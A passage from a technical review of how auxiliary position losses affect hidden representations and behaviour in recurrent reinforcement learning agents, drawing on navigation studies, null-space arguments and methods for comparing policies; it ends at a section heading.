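Removing the position loss also removes the position head, which leaves nothing to measure during training. A stop-gradient control avoids this. The agent keeps the same head, trained on the same target, but the training procedure treats the hidden state as a constant when it computes the head's gradient:

$$L = L_{\text{RL}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[\lVert g_\phi(\operatorname{sg}[h_t]) - p_t \rVert_2^2\big]$$

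Here $\theta$ is the agent's weights, $g_\phi$ is the head with weights $\phi$, and $\operatorname{sg}$ passes the hidden state forward unchanged but has a derivative of zero, so the position error trains $\phi$ but not $\theta$. The head learns to decode whatever position information the reward objective produces.

In ForageWorld, this control would have provided the missing error curve for the head in agents without the position loss. It would also have made it possible to check whether those agents, too, return to places where the head is inaccurate.

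The head in a stop-gradient agent is similar to a probe, but it has to track a hidden state that changes throughout training, whereas researchers fit a probe to a fixed network. A probe fitted after training might therefore do well even if the head does badly.

Gradient clipping can also make the control fail. Simmons-Edler and colleagues limited the norm (overall length) of the gradient to 1, a common precaution against very large updates. If the limit applies to all weights together, the head can affect the agent even with its gradient blocked. Suppose the agent's gradient has a norm of 0.8 and the head's has a norm of 1.5. The combined norm is √(0.8² + 1.5²) = 1.7, so clipping shrinks both gradients by about 40%, including the part that trains the policy. Limiting the head's gradient separately solves this.

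Wijmans and colleagues came close to this design. They trained decoders and a second agent on the memory of a navigation agent, without letting gradients flow back into the navigation agent. But they did this after the navigation agent had finished training, so they had no matching condition in which gradients did flow back.

To show that position in particular improves performance, researchers still need to compare the agent with one trained on a different auxiliary target. The same control is useful for studying representations, because a spatial representation can change for reasons other than the spatial content of the loss. Liu and Borisyuk report that every auxiliary prediction task in the water maze study made the network's units more sensitive to the agent's heading. Even predicting the number of steps left had this effect, although the agents barely learned that task and it has no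 direct connection with heading.

### Categories and numbers in a simulated water maze

Liu and Borisyuk's study is useful because it compares many targets in one task. The agent has to find an invisible platform 20 units wide in a square box 300 units wide. It sees the colour and distance of the walls along 12 lines of sight within a narrow field of view. In the main version, all walls look the same except for a small poster on the north wall. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the platform and nothing otherwise, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps. Liu and Borisyuk trained ten agents per condition for 3 million steps with PPO, the algorithm used in ForageWorld.

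The numerical targets were the distance to the goal, the angle between the agent's heading and north or east (or both), and the number of steps left. The categorical targets were the quarter of the maze the agent was in, the wall it was facing, and whether turning left or right was the quicker way to face north or east. None of the numerical targets was a pair of coordinates, so the study doesn't directly test a position loss like the one in ForageWorld.

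Only one numerical target, the angle to east, had a significant effect on performance, improving it throughout training. The categorical targets led to better final policies but slowed early learning, although the effect was less certain for left or right turns towards east. Agents trained on reward alone often circled at a fixed distance from the walls until they ran into the platform. Late in training, agents with categorical targets almost never did this and instead headed more directly for the platform. Their units also had clearer spatial tuning, with each active in a more compact region of the maze. This tuning was strongest in agents trained to predict which quarter of the maze they were in.

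Liu and Borisyuk suggest that a useful auxiliary task is neither too hard nor too easy, and that categorical tasks more often fall in between. That may be right, but the tasks also differed in other ways. In the most closely matched pair, the angle to east and the left-or-right turn towards east, the numerical task helped more. The losses also have different scales. The numerical targets ran from 0 to 1, and for values spread evenly over that range, a head that always outputs the average has a squared error of about 0.08. A head that gives four categories equal probability has a cross-entropy of about 1.39. Unless the weights made up for this, the categorical losses influenced training much more strongly.

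Their baseline agent was also fairly weak. They used batches of 1,600 steps because agents trained with that batch size could learn the task but had room to improve. With batches of 3,200 or more, agents trained on reward alone consistently reached good final policies. An auxiliary loss may therefore change the behaviour of a weak agent but not that of a well-trained one, so whether an experiment finds a dissociation can depend on the amount of data per update.

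The numerical targets come closest to dissociating spatial representations from behaviour. They improved spatial tuning slightly, and most did not change performance significantly. But agents trained with these targets increased their use of spatial strategies more steadily over training than the reward-only agents did, so their behaviour did change a little, judging by movement patterns.

### Directions and distances to objects

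Marza and colleagues had the more practical aim of making agents better at finding things. Their agent has to visit three coloured cylinders in a given order in a 3D scan of a real building, and it finds out which one comes next only after reaching the previous one. It may pass the third cylinder while looking for the first, so it benefits from remembering where that cylinder was. The agent sees colour and depth and has 2,500 steps to finish. The researchers tested it in buildings it had not seen in training.

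Three small heads were added to the recurrent layer. The first predicts whether the agent has already seen the current target, the second predicts the target's direction in 12 bins of 30 degrees, and the third predicts its distance in 36 bins.

The gains were large. An agent whose only memory was a recurrent layer completed 16.7% of test episodes on reward alone and 43.0% with the three losses, averaged over four training runs. The researchers also tested an agent with a built-in spatial map, which it fills with features from its camera. On the validation buildings, its success rate depended on which losses they used:

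| Auxiliary losses | Episodes completed |
|---|---|
| None | 21.8% |
| Seen or not | 22.4% |
| Distance | 27.3% |
| Direction | 40.2% |
| Direction and distance | 44.3% |
| All three | 49.2% |

Direction accounts for most of the improvement. The better agents' figures vary by 4 to 7 points between runs, so the order of the last two rows is less certain than the gap between the first row and the rest.

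Marza and colleagues also trained an agent that receives a correct map of all the objects it has seen so far. The losses raised its success rate from 32.8% to 44.0%, even though the map already contains the information that the heads predict. This suggests that the losses do more than supply missing information. The researchers think the losses may improve the agent's spatial reasoning, but the losses may also just help the network learn to read the map sooner. Either way, a policy can fail to make good use of information in the network's input.

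To see how the losses affected the representation, they fitted linear probes for the same three quantities to agents trained with and without the losses. The probes did better on the agents trained with them. But they trained each probe on its own agent's episodes, and an agent that finds its targets more often also produces different data, as the researchers point out. In any case, behaviour and representation both changed a great deal, so although the auxiliary losses worked, they are a poor candidate for producing a dissociation.

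### Predicting the next state

Fang and Stachenfeld did not use position as a target at all. Their agent looks for a hidden reward on a grid of 8 by 8 cells. An encoder turns each observation into a short vector $z_t$, called the latent state. One small network uses this vector to estimate the value of each action, and another, $T$, predicts how the vector will change after the action. In the simplest version, the loss is

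$$L_{+} = \lVert z_t + T(z_t, a_t) - z_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

On its own, this loss has a trivial solution in which the encoder maps every observation to the same vector, so the latent state never changes and the prediction is perfect. Fang and Stachenfeld therefore added a term that pushes apart the latent states of randomly chosen observations.

With ten units in the latent state, all agents learned the task, though those with the predictive loss needed fewer training steps. Their latent states had quite different layouts, however. In reward-only agents, the states near the reward took up much of the space. The term that pushes states apart spread them out evenly, regardless of which cells were neighbours. With the full predictive loss, the layout resembled the actual grid. With a smaller latent state, only the agents with the predictive loss still learned the task reliably.

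This is closer to a dissociation than any result from the water maze or the scanned buildings, at least if behaviour means the final score in a network with enough capacity. The design also removes a common confound. In most of the experiments, the agents learned from randomly chosen actions and used their own policies only in testing, so differences between their representations can't come from different routes taken during training.

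But the change was in how the latent states were arranged, and position may have been decodable in every agent. The observation is a bird's-eye picture that shows the agent's location, so the encoder only has to keep this information. Fang and Stachenfeld also report that $T$ developed many more place fields, meaning units that are active in one compact region, with the predictive loss than without it. Nothing trains $T$ without the predictive loss, so this comparison is less informative than it sounds.

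The equal scores were also specific to the training task. When the researchers moved the reward, kept the encoder fixed and retrained only the value network, agents that had learned to predict further ahead adapted faster. But when they left the reward in place and scrambled which cells connected to which, agents with the predictive loss did worse than agents with only the term that pushes states apart.

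### Agents that learn position from reward alone

The reward-only agent is the natural comparison for an agent with a position loss. It may still have a position code, since several groups have found spatial representations in agents trained without a position loss.

In the best-known example, Wijmans and colleagues trained "blind" agents to walk to a point in a virtual copy of a real house, given the point's coordinates relative to the start. The agents could sense only their own movement. They earned rewards for getting closer to the goal and for reaching it. In houses they had never visited, they reached the goal 95.1% of the time, while agents without memory almost never did.

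The researchers then trained a decoder to draw a floor plan from the agent's final hidden state. They scored each drawing by dividing the area where it overlaps the true plan by the total area the two cover. The average was 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for an untrained network led along the same routes. They also gave the final hidden state to a second agent, which made the same trip without the first agent's detours. Its routes scored 85.0% for efficiency, compared with 62.9% for the first agent. The comparison with an untrained network is worth copying because a recurrent network with random weights also retains some trace of its inputs.

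However, the blind agents receive their position relative to the start as an input at every step, so they don't need to path-integrate, and finding their current position in the hidden state would have been no surprise. The study shows that reward can lead a network to remember walls and past locations when it is given its position. The decoders for the floor plan and past locations were nonlinear, so a linear probe might have found less. The study found no convincing evidence of such floor plans in agents that also had a depth camera. Wijmans and colleagues suspect that maps emerge only when there is no easier way to solve the task.

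Position codes can also depend on which movements the agent can choose. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng (2022), in *Navigation task and action space drive the emergence of egocentric and allocentric spatial representations*, trained agents without recurrent memory in a square room with differently coloured walls. In one task, the goal was invisible and always in the same place. Some agents chose among compass directions, and others could only go forward or turn left or right. Both groups learned at about the same speed, and the compass group performed slightly better by the end. Yet place-like units, which are active in one region whichever way the agent faces, appeared only in the compass group.

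On the training task, this looks like a difference in representation with little difference in performance. But when Vijayabaskaran and Cheng started the agents from new locations, those that moved by turning did worse, and the gap widened in larger rooms. The researchers think these agents had memorised sequences of moves for particular views. The place-like units also mattered for performance, since adding noise to them did more harm than adding it to other types of unit. The agents without place-like units may still have had a position code, because a probe can read position from many units combined, even if none has a place field of its own.

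The type of memory also matters. *Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator* (Lin, Yiu and Leibold, 2025) describes an agent whose memory imitates part of the hippocampus, a brain region involved in navigation. A visual network, trained beforehand and then fixed, reduces each view to 16 features, about 2.5% of which are active on average. Each active feature starts a signal that moves along its own chain of units, one unit per step, so the pattern of activity at any moment records what the agent saw and how long ago. The researchers set the chains by hand, kept them fixed, and used reward to train the layers before and after them.

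In a maze with a fixed layout and an invisible goal, the hippocampus-inspired agents developed place fields and succeeded 86% of the time with sparse input, compared with 56% for an LSTM. With dense input, the LSTM succeeded 93% of the time and the hippocampus-inspired agents 71%, but the LSTM's units had no localised place fields. The best navigator therefore did not have the most map-like units. The hippocampus-inspired agents also tended to converge on a few habitual paths more than the LSTM agents did.

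Liu and Borisyuk (2024), in *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tracked spatial tuning in agents with a recurrent layer as they trained on reward alone in a maze with a shortcut that was open in some episodes. Spatial tuning developed early and then stayed about the same, while the agents kept learning to use the shortcut. This is the reverse kind of dissociation, but it holds only for the tuning of single units, because the activity of the whole layer continued to change and came to reflect the route the agent was about to take.

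### Why reward alone might not be enough in ForageWorld

In ForageWorld, a linear probe found no position code in agents trained on reward alone. Results from other reward-only agents seem to conflict with this, but differences between the tasks could explain the conflict.

| Study | Layout | Source of position | What the researchers looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wijmans and colleagues | New houses in testing | Given as an input | Floor plan and past locations, with nonlinear decoders | Found |
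| Vijayabaskaran and Cheng | Fixed | Coloured walls | Place-like units | Found with compass actions only |
| Lin and colleagues | Fixed | Sequence of views | Place fields | Found, but not in the LSTM |
| Liu and Borisyuk (shortcut maze) | Fixed, except for the shortcut | Walls and memory | Spatial tuning of units | Found |
| Simmons-Edler and colleagues | New in every episode | Movement inferred from the view | Coordinates, with a linear probe | Not found |

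In a fixed layout, a view unique to one place keeps that link throughout training, so the network's weights can gradually store it. A ForageWorld agent can't learn this way because it faces unfamiliar layouts. It can't use a lake to find its position until it has worked out where the lake is, which requires path integration from the start of the episode. The blind agents also faced unfamiliar layouts, but their sensors did the path integration. None of the four studies with positive results required an agent to learn path integration from a changing view in an unfamiliar place through reward alone.

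The rewards also differ. In the other tasks, the agent is rewarded for reaching a particular location, while a ForageWorld agent is rewarded for staying fed, watered, rested and healthy, and it can eat any cow it finds. Knowing its exact coordinates may improve its chances only slightly and after a long delay, so the reward may be a weak signal for learning them, whereas a position loss provides a correction at every step.

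The linear probe may also have missed a position code. The easiest test would be to fit a nonlinear decoder to the hidden states of the reward-only agents and compare it with the same decoder on an untrained network. If the decoder could recover position, the loss would have changed the form of an existing code rather than created one. If it could not, the next step would be to keep the arena fixed across episodes, or to give the agent its last action as an input, and see whether a position code appears without the loss.

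## How the hidden state can change while the actions stay the same

A position loss can add a position code to the hidden state without changing any action probability. A recurrent network usually has far more units than there are actions, so at a single time step its hidden state can vary in many ways that don't affect the policy head's output, which leaves plenty of room for a position code. Over many steps, the recurrent weights also matter, because they can turn a difference that doesn't affect the current action into a different action later.

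### Directions with no effect on the policy

Suppose the policy head is linear. It multiplies the hidden state by a weight matrix $W$ to get one number per action, the logit, and then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$z = W h, \qquad \pi(a) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

Adding a vector $\delta$ to $h$ leaves every probability unchanged if $\delta$ is in the null space of $W$, meaning $W\delta = 0$. The probabilities also stay the same if $\delta$ adds the same constant $c$ to every logit, because the factor $e^c$ cancels from the numerator and denominator of the softmax.

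*Constraints on neural redundancy* describes a similar case from neuroscience, in which brain activity moves a cursor. A matrix converts ten numbers that summarise the activity into the two components of the cursor's velocity. The activity can therefore change along eight of the ten dimensions without affecting the cursor.

For an agent, only the differences between logits matter, and $n$ actions have $n - 1$ independent differences. A hidden state with $N$ units therefore has at least $N - (n-1)$ free directions. With 512 units and 20 actions, that is at least 493, and a position on a flat map needs only two. (The value head takes up one more direction, which can matter during training.)

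A position code may lie partly outside the free directions. In this example, a random direction has on average 19/512 of its squared length, or about 4%, in the directions that affect the policy. The component in those directions is roughly a fifth of the full length, so a randomly placed code would weakly affect the actions. Training on reward works against this effect only if the effect lowers reward.

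### An example with three units

Take an agent with three units and two actions, west and east. The logit for west is $h_1$ and the logit for east is $h_2$, so the choice depends only on their difference:

$$P(\text{west}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(h_1 - h_2)}}$$

Suppose the agent sees food to the west and the difference is 2, which gives west a probability of 0.88. In a reward-only agent the hidden state might be (1, −1, 0). In an agent with a position loss that is now $x$ cells east of its start, it could be either of these:

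$$(1,\ -1,\ x) \qquad \text{or} \qquad (x+1,\ x-1,\ 0)$$

For $x = 5$, the two states are (1, −1, 5) and (6, 4, 0). Both have a difference of 2, so west still has a probability of 0.88, and the same holds for any other $x$. A linear probe recovers $x$ exactly in both cases, from $h_3$ in the first and from the average of $h_1$ and $h_2$ in the second. (A GRU's units normally stay between −1 and 1, so a real network would have to store a scaled-down position, which a probe can scale up again.)

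The second version is easy to misread because the units that carry position also determine the action. Suppose a researcher tests unit 1 by setting it to zero. At $x = 5$ the difference becomes −4, and the probability of west falls to 0.02. At $x = -5$, where the state was (−4, −6, 0), the difference becomes 6 and the probability rises to almost 1. Zeroing the unit has made the agent's choice depend heavily on position, which had no effect on the intact agent's choice.

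*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) points out that a rotation can spread two independent computations over every unit while keeping them in separate subspaces, or sets of directions. In some recurrent networks trained on many cognitive tasks, analysing subspaces revealed a strong separation of functions that analysing single units did not show.

### What recurrence adds

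The position code must also not affect later actions through the recurrent weights. Suppose these weights add a tenth of $h_3$ to $h_1$ at the next step, when the logit difference would otherwise be 2 again. If the agent is 5 cells east of its start, the difference becomes 2.5 and the probability of west rises from 0.88 to 0.92. If it is 5 cells west, the difference becomes 1.5 and the probability falls to 0.82. The position code now biases the agent slightly towards its start, although the policy head has not changed. If the weights added a tenth of $h_3$ to both $h_1$ and $h_2$, the probabilities would not change, because the logit difference would still be 2.

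For a linear recurrent network, $h_{t+1} = A h_t + B o_{t+1}$, one can state the condition exactly. Let $\bar{W}$ be $W$ with the average of its rows subtracted from each row, so that $\bar{W}\delta = 0$ whenever $\delta$ changes no probability. After $k$ steps, a change $\delta$ in the hidden state has become $A^k \delta$. It stays silent, meaning that it never affects an action probability, if and only if

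$$\bar{W} A^k \delta = 0 \quad \text{for } k = 0, 1, 2, \dots$$

The case $k = 0$ is the earlier condition for a single step. Checking up to $k = N - 1$ is enough, because higher powers of $A$ are linear combinations of the lower ones. Control theorists call such directions unobservable because they cannot be detected from the outputs, however long the outputs are recorded.

This condition is much stricter than the one for a single step. With 20 actions, each value of $k$ can rule out up to 19 more directions. If the recurrent weights have no special structure, the conditions for the current step and the next 26 rule out all 512 directions. An exactly silent code therefore requires a particular arrangement of weights, such as a group of units that receives information about movement from the rest of the network but sends nothing back. A code can also be effectively silent if its effect on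 the logits is too small to matter.

Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, calculated these delayed effects in linear networks that have to reproduce a number after a delay. They work in continuous time, where the matrix exponential $e^{As}$ takes the place of $A^k$. For a readout with weights $c$, a small push along direction $v$ changes the output a time $s$ later in proportion to

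$$c^\top e^{As} v$$

In networks optimised to keep total activity low, the directions with the most variance were not the ones with the most influence on the output. The signal grew as it passed through a chain of directions, so a small disturbance early in the chain could have a large effect. In networks optimised for small weights, a single persistent direction aligned with the readout produced the output. The variance that a position code accounts for is therefore a poor guide to its influence, because a high-variance code can have almost no effect on the agent's actions and a low-variance code can strongly affect them.

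A similar problem arises in the motor cortex, where neurons prepare a movement before it starts. The muscles may stay still because this preparatory activity remains in the null space of the readout to the muscles. In the model from *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation*, the activity left the null space slightly at first, which made the hand drift. Penalising early movement can produce networks that use feedback to prevent this. For an agent with a position loss, the reward objective acts as such a penalty only when the change in the agent's actions lowers its reward.

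### Why the argument is only local in nonlinear networks

In a GRU, the matrix that carries a small change from one step to the next is the derivative of the new hidden state with respect to the old one. This matrix differs from step to step, partly because the gates depend on the hidden state, so the condition above holds only for small changes around a particular sequence of states. Encoding position along an otherwise free direction could shift a gate and change how long the network retains the location of food the agent has seen.

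A policy head with more than one layer has a similar effect. Suppose the logit difference in the three-unit example were

$$h_1 - h_2 + \max(0,\ h_3 - 30)$$

with $h_3$ again equal to $x$. The code is silent until the agent is more than 30 cells east of its start. At 32 cells, the difference rises from 2 to 4 and the probability of west from 0.88 to 0.98. An agent that starts in the centre of a 24-cell arena never gets that far, so tests there would find no effect of position. In a 96-cell arena, the same network would turn back before reaching the edge.

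In the earlier example, a nonlinear head still has at least 493 free directions at every hidden state, but these directions can differ between states. A code that a linear probe can read uses the same directions everywhere, so changing it may affect the head's output in some situations and not in others. A change in the null space of the head's first weight matrix never affects the output, because it doesn't reach the later layers. But if that matrix has as many outputs as inputs, there may be no nonzero directions in its null space.

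### What Braun, Grant and Saxe proved

The three-unit example shows that one policy can go with different hidden states. For a simpler class of networks, Braun and colleagues worked out every hidden representation that is compatible with the best possible performance on a task. Their networks have two layers and no nonlinearity:

$$\hat{y} = W_2 W_1 x, \qquad h = W_1 x$$

The analysis covers only networks that have reached the lowest possible error. It assumes that the loss is convex and differentiable, such as the squared error, and that the hidden layer has at least as many units as the smaller of the input and output layers. It makes no assumptions about the structure of the training data or the learning algorithm.

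The simplest way to change the hidden layer without changing the output is to replace $W_1$ by $Q W_1$ and $W_2$ by $W_2 Q^{-1}$, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix. The hidden layer can change in more ways when some variation in the input is irrelevant to the target, because the first layer can pass this variation on as long as the second layer can cancel it. The proof shows that this allows almost any hidden representation. To illustrate it, the researchers trained a network to place 16 items in a hierarchy and arranged the items' hidden states in the shape of an elephant.

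Their other main result is that this freedom is limited in two groups of optimal networks. Those with the smallest weights have hidden representations that are fixed up to rotation and reflection, and they discard irrelevant input. The same is true of those that minimise the size of the hidden activity plus the size of the readout weights. Only this second group has the lowest expected error when random noise disturbs the weights. Noise in the input doesn't restrict the representation in this way.

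These results suggest why a position loss could affect decoding so much. If the best actions don't depend on position, position is irrelevant input, and training that favours small weights would remove it from the hidden layer. A position loss makes position part of the target, so even the smallest optimal network has to keep it. Networks trained with and without the position loss can still compute the same actions.

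For nonlinear networks, Braun and colleagues relied mainly on constructions and simulations. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, they reshaped the hidden activity for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted labels for any of the training set. Keeping the labels is a weaker requirement than keeping the output probabilities, just as an agent's most likely action can stay the same while the probabilities of its other actions change. They also changed the representation without changing the output at all, for example by adding hidden units with arbitrary incoming weights and no outgoing ones. The third unit in the example above is such a unit if it has no recurrent connections to the other two.

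The proof applies to recurrent agents only as an argument about what is possible. It concerns a fixed dataset, whereas an agent's actions determine what it observes next and, during training, what it learns from. It also requires the lowest possible error, which a reinforcement learning agent seldom reaches in a complex environment. Finally, it describes the optimal networks but doesn't show which of them training will produce.

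### Evidence from recurrent networks

Experiments on recurrent networks suggest that very different hidden states can support similar performance, though usually not identical outputs. In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) trained a reference network on a task, then trained a second network with an extra penalty if its hidden activity could linearly predict the reference network's. They applied the penalty only to activity in the null spaces of the two readouts, because both networks need similar output activity to do the task.

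The resulting networks solved the tasks in unusual ways. In one task, the network had to add up one of two noisy signals, depending on a cue. A linear decoder could easily identify the relevant signal from an ordinary network's activity, but only a nonlinear decoder reached similar accuracy for the first alternative network. The alternative networks usually performed slightly worse under the training conditions and sometimes better under harder ones. In a memory task, the first alternative network did significantly better when noise was high and the delay long, but worse when there was little to remember. The outputs changed even though the penalty acted directly only on activity that had no immediate effect on them.

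Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, compared 3,400 networks on four tasks, including path integration. They stopped training each network at a fixed error for its task, so networks trained on the same task performed about equally well. The networks' errors differed more on trials twice as long.

In one of the tasks, a network reports which of two pulses was larger. Adding an auxiliary loss for reporting the size of the difference produced additional line attractors, which are lines of stable states that can store a continuous quantity. It also made networks with different seeds more alike, both in their dynamics and in how well they performed with longer delays. The auxiliary loss therefore affected behaviour under new conditions even though the networks had reached similar errors in training.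 A position loss could do the same, which is a reason to compare agents in unfamiliar arenas and over long episodes.

### Why a position loss may still change behaviour

A position loss can change what an agent does in at least three ways, even when its network has room for a silent code. Varying the size of the arena, the size of the network or the weight of the loss should have different effects depending on which of these is responsible.

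The task may require the agent to know its position when reward alone fails to teach it. The loss then supplies information that the policy learns to use. The benefit should grow with the size of the arena and persist in large networks, since the obstacle is the training signal, not a lack of units. As the weight on the loss increases, the benefit should rise until position is accurate enough for the task, then level off. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) found a comparable pattern in counting tasks, where training on the true state helped little with the easiest counters and most with the hardest.

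A network can also be too small for both objectives. With two units and two actions, the policy uses one direction, $h_1 - h_2$, which leaves one for position. That is enough for the east–west coordinate, but a linear code that also included the north–south coordinate would have to overlap with the policy's direction. In a network with 512 units, storing two coordinates takes little capacity, though the network also needs capacity to update them from a changing view. If capacity is the problem, the position loss should lower reward in small networks and have less effect in larger ones. The reduction should grow with the weight on the position loss, and probably with the size of the arena if the network has to track position over longer distances.

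This prediction assumes that the two objectives require different information. In Fang and Stachenfeld's grid task, only the agents with a predictive loss learned reliably when the network was small, so an auxiliary loss can also help a small network use its units well. Training more seeds at small sizes is also worthwhile, because Huang and colleagues found that small networks vary more between seeds.

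Finally, the added gradients can alter the course of learning. They affect the policy only through the shared representation, as *Learning State Representations from Random Deep Action-conditional Predictions* (2021) describes for a standard design. A simple case shows when this happens. Let a linear layer compute the hidden state $h = Ms$ from an input $s$, and let the position head output $Vh$. One gradient step of size $\eta$ on the weights $M$ to reduce the position loss changes the logits for another input $s'$ by

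$$\Delta z = -2\eta\lambda\,(s \cdot s')\, W V^\top (Vh - p)$$

This is zero if $W V^\top = 0$, meaning the two heads read directions at right angles to each other. Two randomly initialised heads in a large network only approximately satisfy this. In a recurrent network, the gradient also reaches earlier hidden states, where it can affect the logits even if the heads are at right angles. Adam, the optimiser used in ForageWorld, can have the same effect because it rescales the update for each weight separately. Once the policy changes a little, the agent collects different experience, and the difference can grow.

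Such an effect may not consistently help or harm the agent. It could resemble the difference between two seeds, or a shift in when the agent acquires a skill. If the loss made ForageWorld agents start to travel a few thousand rounds earlier or later, agents compared around that point could behave very differently and still end up much the same. A larger loss weight should increase the disturbance, but the sizes of the arena and the network don't clearly predict its direction.

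| Cause | Larger arena | Larger network | Higher loss weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone fails to teach position | Benefit grows | Benefit remains | Benefit grows, then levels off |
| Network too small for both objectives | Harm probably grows | Harm shrinks | Harm grows |
| Altered course of learning | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Larger effect, for better or worse |

*Reinforcement Learning with Automated Auxiliary Loss Search* (2022) compares the average performance of auxiliary losses with and without certain components. Reconstructing the state helped agents that observed images but hurt those that observed a short list of numbers. For the second group, some common components, such as predicting the reward, were very harmful. Either limited capacity or disrupted learning could explain such results, so the harm alone does not identify the cause.

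In ForageWorld, removing the position loss lowered performance only in large arenas, which fits the first explanation best. If capacity were short, removing the loss should have improved performance. But general training of the memory, a form of the third explanation, could also matter more in large arenas, so arena size alone can't distinguish the first explanation from the third.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues also found that a 64-unit network performed much worse than the standard one, but they did not compare small networks with and without the loss. They chose the loss weight as a compromise, which suggests that some weights improved position encoding but reduced performance. If so, the loss may help at a low weight by teaching position but hurt at a high weight for another reason. Repeating the high-weight runs with more than 512 units would help identify that reason, because the harm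 should shrink if it comes from a shortage of capacity.

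## Testing whether behaviour stayed the same

To claim that a position loss left behaviour unchanged, researchers need a measure of behaviour, a limit on the difference that counts as no change, and enough training runs to rule out a larger one. They also need to test the agents in an environment where losing track of position would lower their performance.

### From total reward to single choices

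Return is the easiest measure to compare, but it combines how much reward an agent earns per step with how long it survives. In ForageWorld, an agent that earns 0.3 per step for 10,000 steps and one that earns 0.5 per step for 6,000 steps both have an undiscounted return of 3,000. Reporting survival time separately distinguishes them, though it doesn't show how either agent stays alive.

Rates of eating, drinking and sleeping show how an agent divides its time, but not how it moves around the arena. In Simmons-Edler and colleagues' study, well-trained agents drank on about 3.4% of steps. Two agents could both drink at that rate even if one stayed beside a lake and the other crossed the arena between visits.

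Measures of space can pick up that difference. The simplest is the number of cells an agent visits. Occupancy entropy also takes into account how evenly it spreads its time:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of time spent in cell $i$. An agent that divides its time equally among 100 cells has an entropy of 4.6. If it spends half its time in one of those cells and divides the rest equally among the other 99, the entropy is 3.0, although the area covered is the same. Neither measure depends on the order of the visits or on which cells they are, so a route and its mirror image score the same. Both also tend to grow with time, so an agent that simply lives longer can look like a better explorer unless researchers compare equal numbers of steps.

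Path segmentation divides a route into types of movement. Simmons-Edler and colleagues clustered step sizes and turning angles in a moving window of seven steps and found short-range, mid-range and long-range movement. Short-range movement tended to occur near food, and mid-range movement often coincided with predators. To compare two agents, researchers should cluster the agents' paths together, because separate clusterings may not produce matching categories. A seven-step window is also too short to show where a 60-step journey is going.

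Choice models come closer to the agent's decisions. The regression on returns to food patches, described earlier, estimates how much each feature of a patch counts. To compare agents with and without a position loss, one can fit them together:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{return})}{1-P(\text{return})} = \beta \cdot x + g\,(\gamma \cdot x)$$

Here $x$ contains a constant and the patch's features, and $g$ is 1 for agents with the loss and 0 for the others. The weights $\gamma$ measure how the loss changes the agents' preferences, so they must be close to zero to support a claim of no change.

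Such preferences can differ between agents that look alike in other ways. In Berg's LSTM agents, a long stay at a patch made a return more likely, while in the GRU agents of the main paper it made a return slightly less likely, with a coefficient of −0.064. (The main paper's caption describes a mild preference for longer stays, which doesn't match the sign.) A choice model can also miss most of what drives a choice, so two agents could match on every coefficient and still choose differently most of the time. For the GRU agents, the reported log-likelihood corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 0.53 for the agent's actual choices, compared with 0.50 for a coin flip.

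### Similar scores, different exploration

A similar final score doesn't show that behaviour stayed the same. In one ForageWorld variant, Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained agents that could see only the rows of cells in front of them, instead of the full rectangle around them. These agents learned faster at first, perhaps because the input was simpler, and ended with similar performance. But they started making long journeys earlier in training and often searched small areas more densely.

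The researchers conclude that final performance hides major differences in behaviour. This may be true, but their movement data for the front-view agents cover only early and middle training. The data show that the two kinds of agent learned to explore in different ways, but not whether they still explored differently once trained. Comparing the same movement measures at the end of training would settle this. It would also be worth comparing agents with and without a position loss at several stages.

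### Comparing policies on the same histories

For the strictest comparison, between action probabilities on the same recorded histories, each recurrent network has to process a history from its first step to build up its own hidden state. A common measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over histories $H$:

$$D(A, B) = \mathbb{E}_H\Big[\sum_a \pi_A(a \mid H)\,\log\frac{\pi_A(a \mid H)}{\pi_B(a \mid H)}\Big]$$

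The divergence between two policies is zero only if they agree on every history with nonzero weight in the average. Suppose agent A gives west, south, north and east probabilities of 0.55, 0.35, 0.05 and 0.05, and agent B gives them 0.50, 0.40, 0.05 and 0.05. The divergence is only about 0.0057 per step, but it adds up over an episode. After 1,000 such steps chosen by A, the sequence of actions would typically be about 300 times as probable under A's policy as under B's.

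A simpler measure is the disagreement rate, which the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes as particularly popular for comparing classifiers. For two agents, it would be the share of histories on which their most likely actions differ. A drop in an action's probability from 0.99 to 0.51 wouldn't count as a disagreement, but a drop from 0.51 to 0.49 would if another action became more likely.

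It is better to record histories from both agents, because those recorded from agent A may take agent B into situations it would never reach by itself. An average can also hide rare but important differences. If two policies diverge by 1.0 when a predator is adjacent, which happens on 1% of steps, and agree otherwise, the average divergence is only 0.01. Conversely, a large divergence may be harmless, for example if the agents pass a rock on different sides. With front-view agents, researchers would have to replay the same path and give each agent its own view of it.

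Even agents trained in the same way can behave very differently. In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) trained two algorithms with ten seeds each on 18 simulated control tasks. Both algorithms earned high returns, but their policies diverged widely between seeds. In a task where a simulated cheetah has to run, one agent began with a small hop, another walked at first, and a third began with a medium-sized hop and moved on to a larger jump. Making the policies more random wherever two value estimates disagreed reduced the divergence about a hundredfold without lowering returns.

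The test should therefore compare the effect of adding a position loss with the effect of changing the seed. With five seeds per group, there are 25 pairs of agents from different groups and 10 pairs within each group. If the divergence between groups is about the same as the divergence within them, the loss changes the policy no more than a new seed does. Even then, a particular agent trained with the loss could still act differently from one trained without it.

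Some researchers compare policies by eye. *SR-Reward* (2025) describes two agents with similar average returns, one trained on the true reward and one on a learned reward. When both received the same observations from 50 recorded trajectories, their plotted actions lined up closely. This is better evidence of similar behaviour than similar returns, but the paper gives no threshold for counting actions as similar.

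### Why a non-significant difference is not enough

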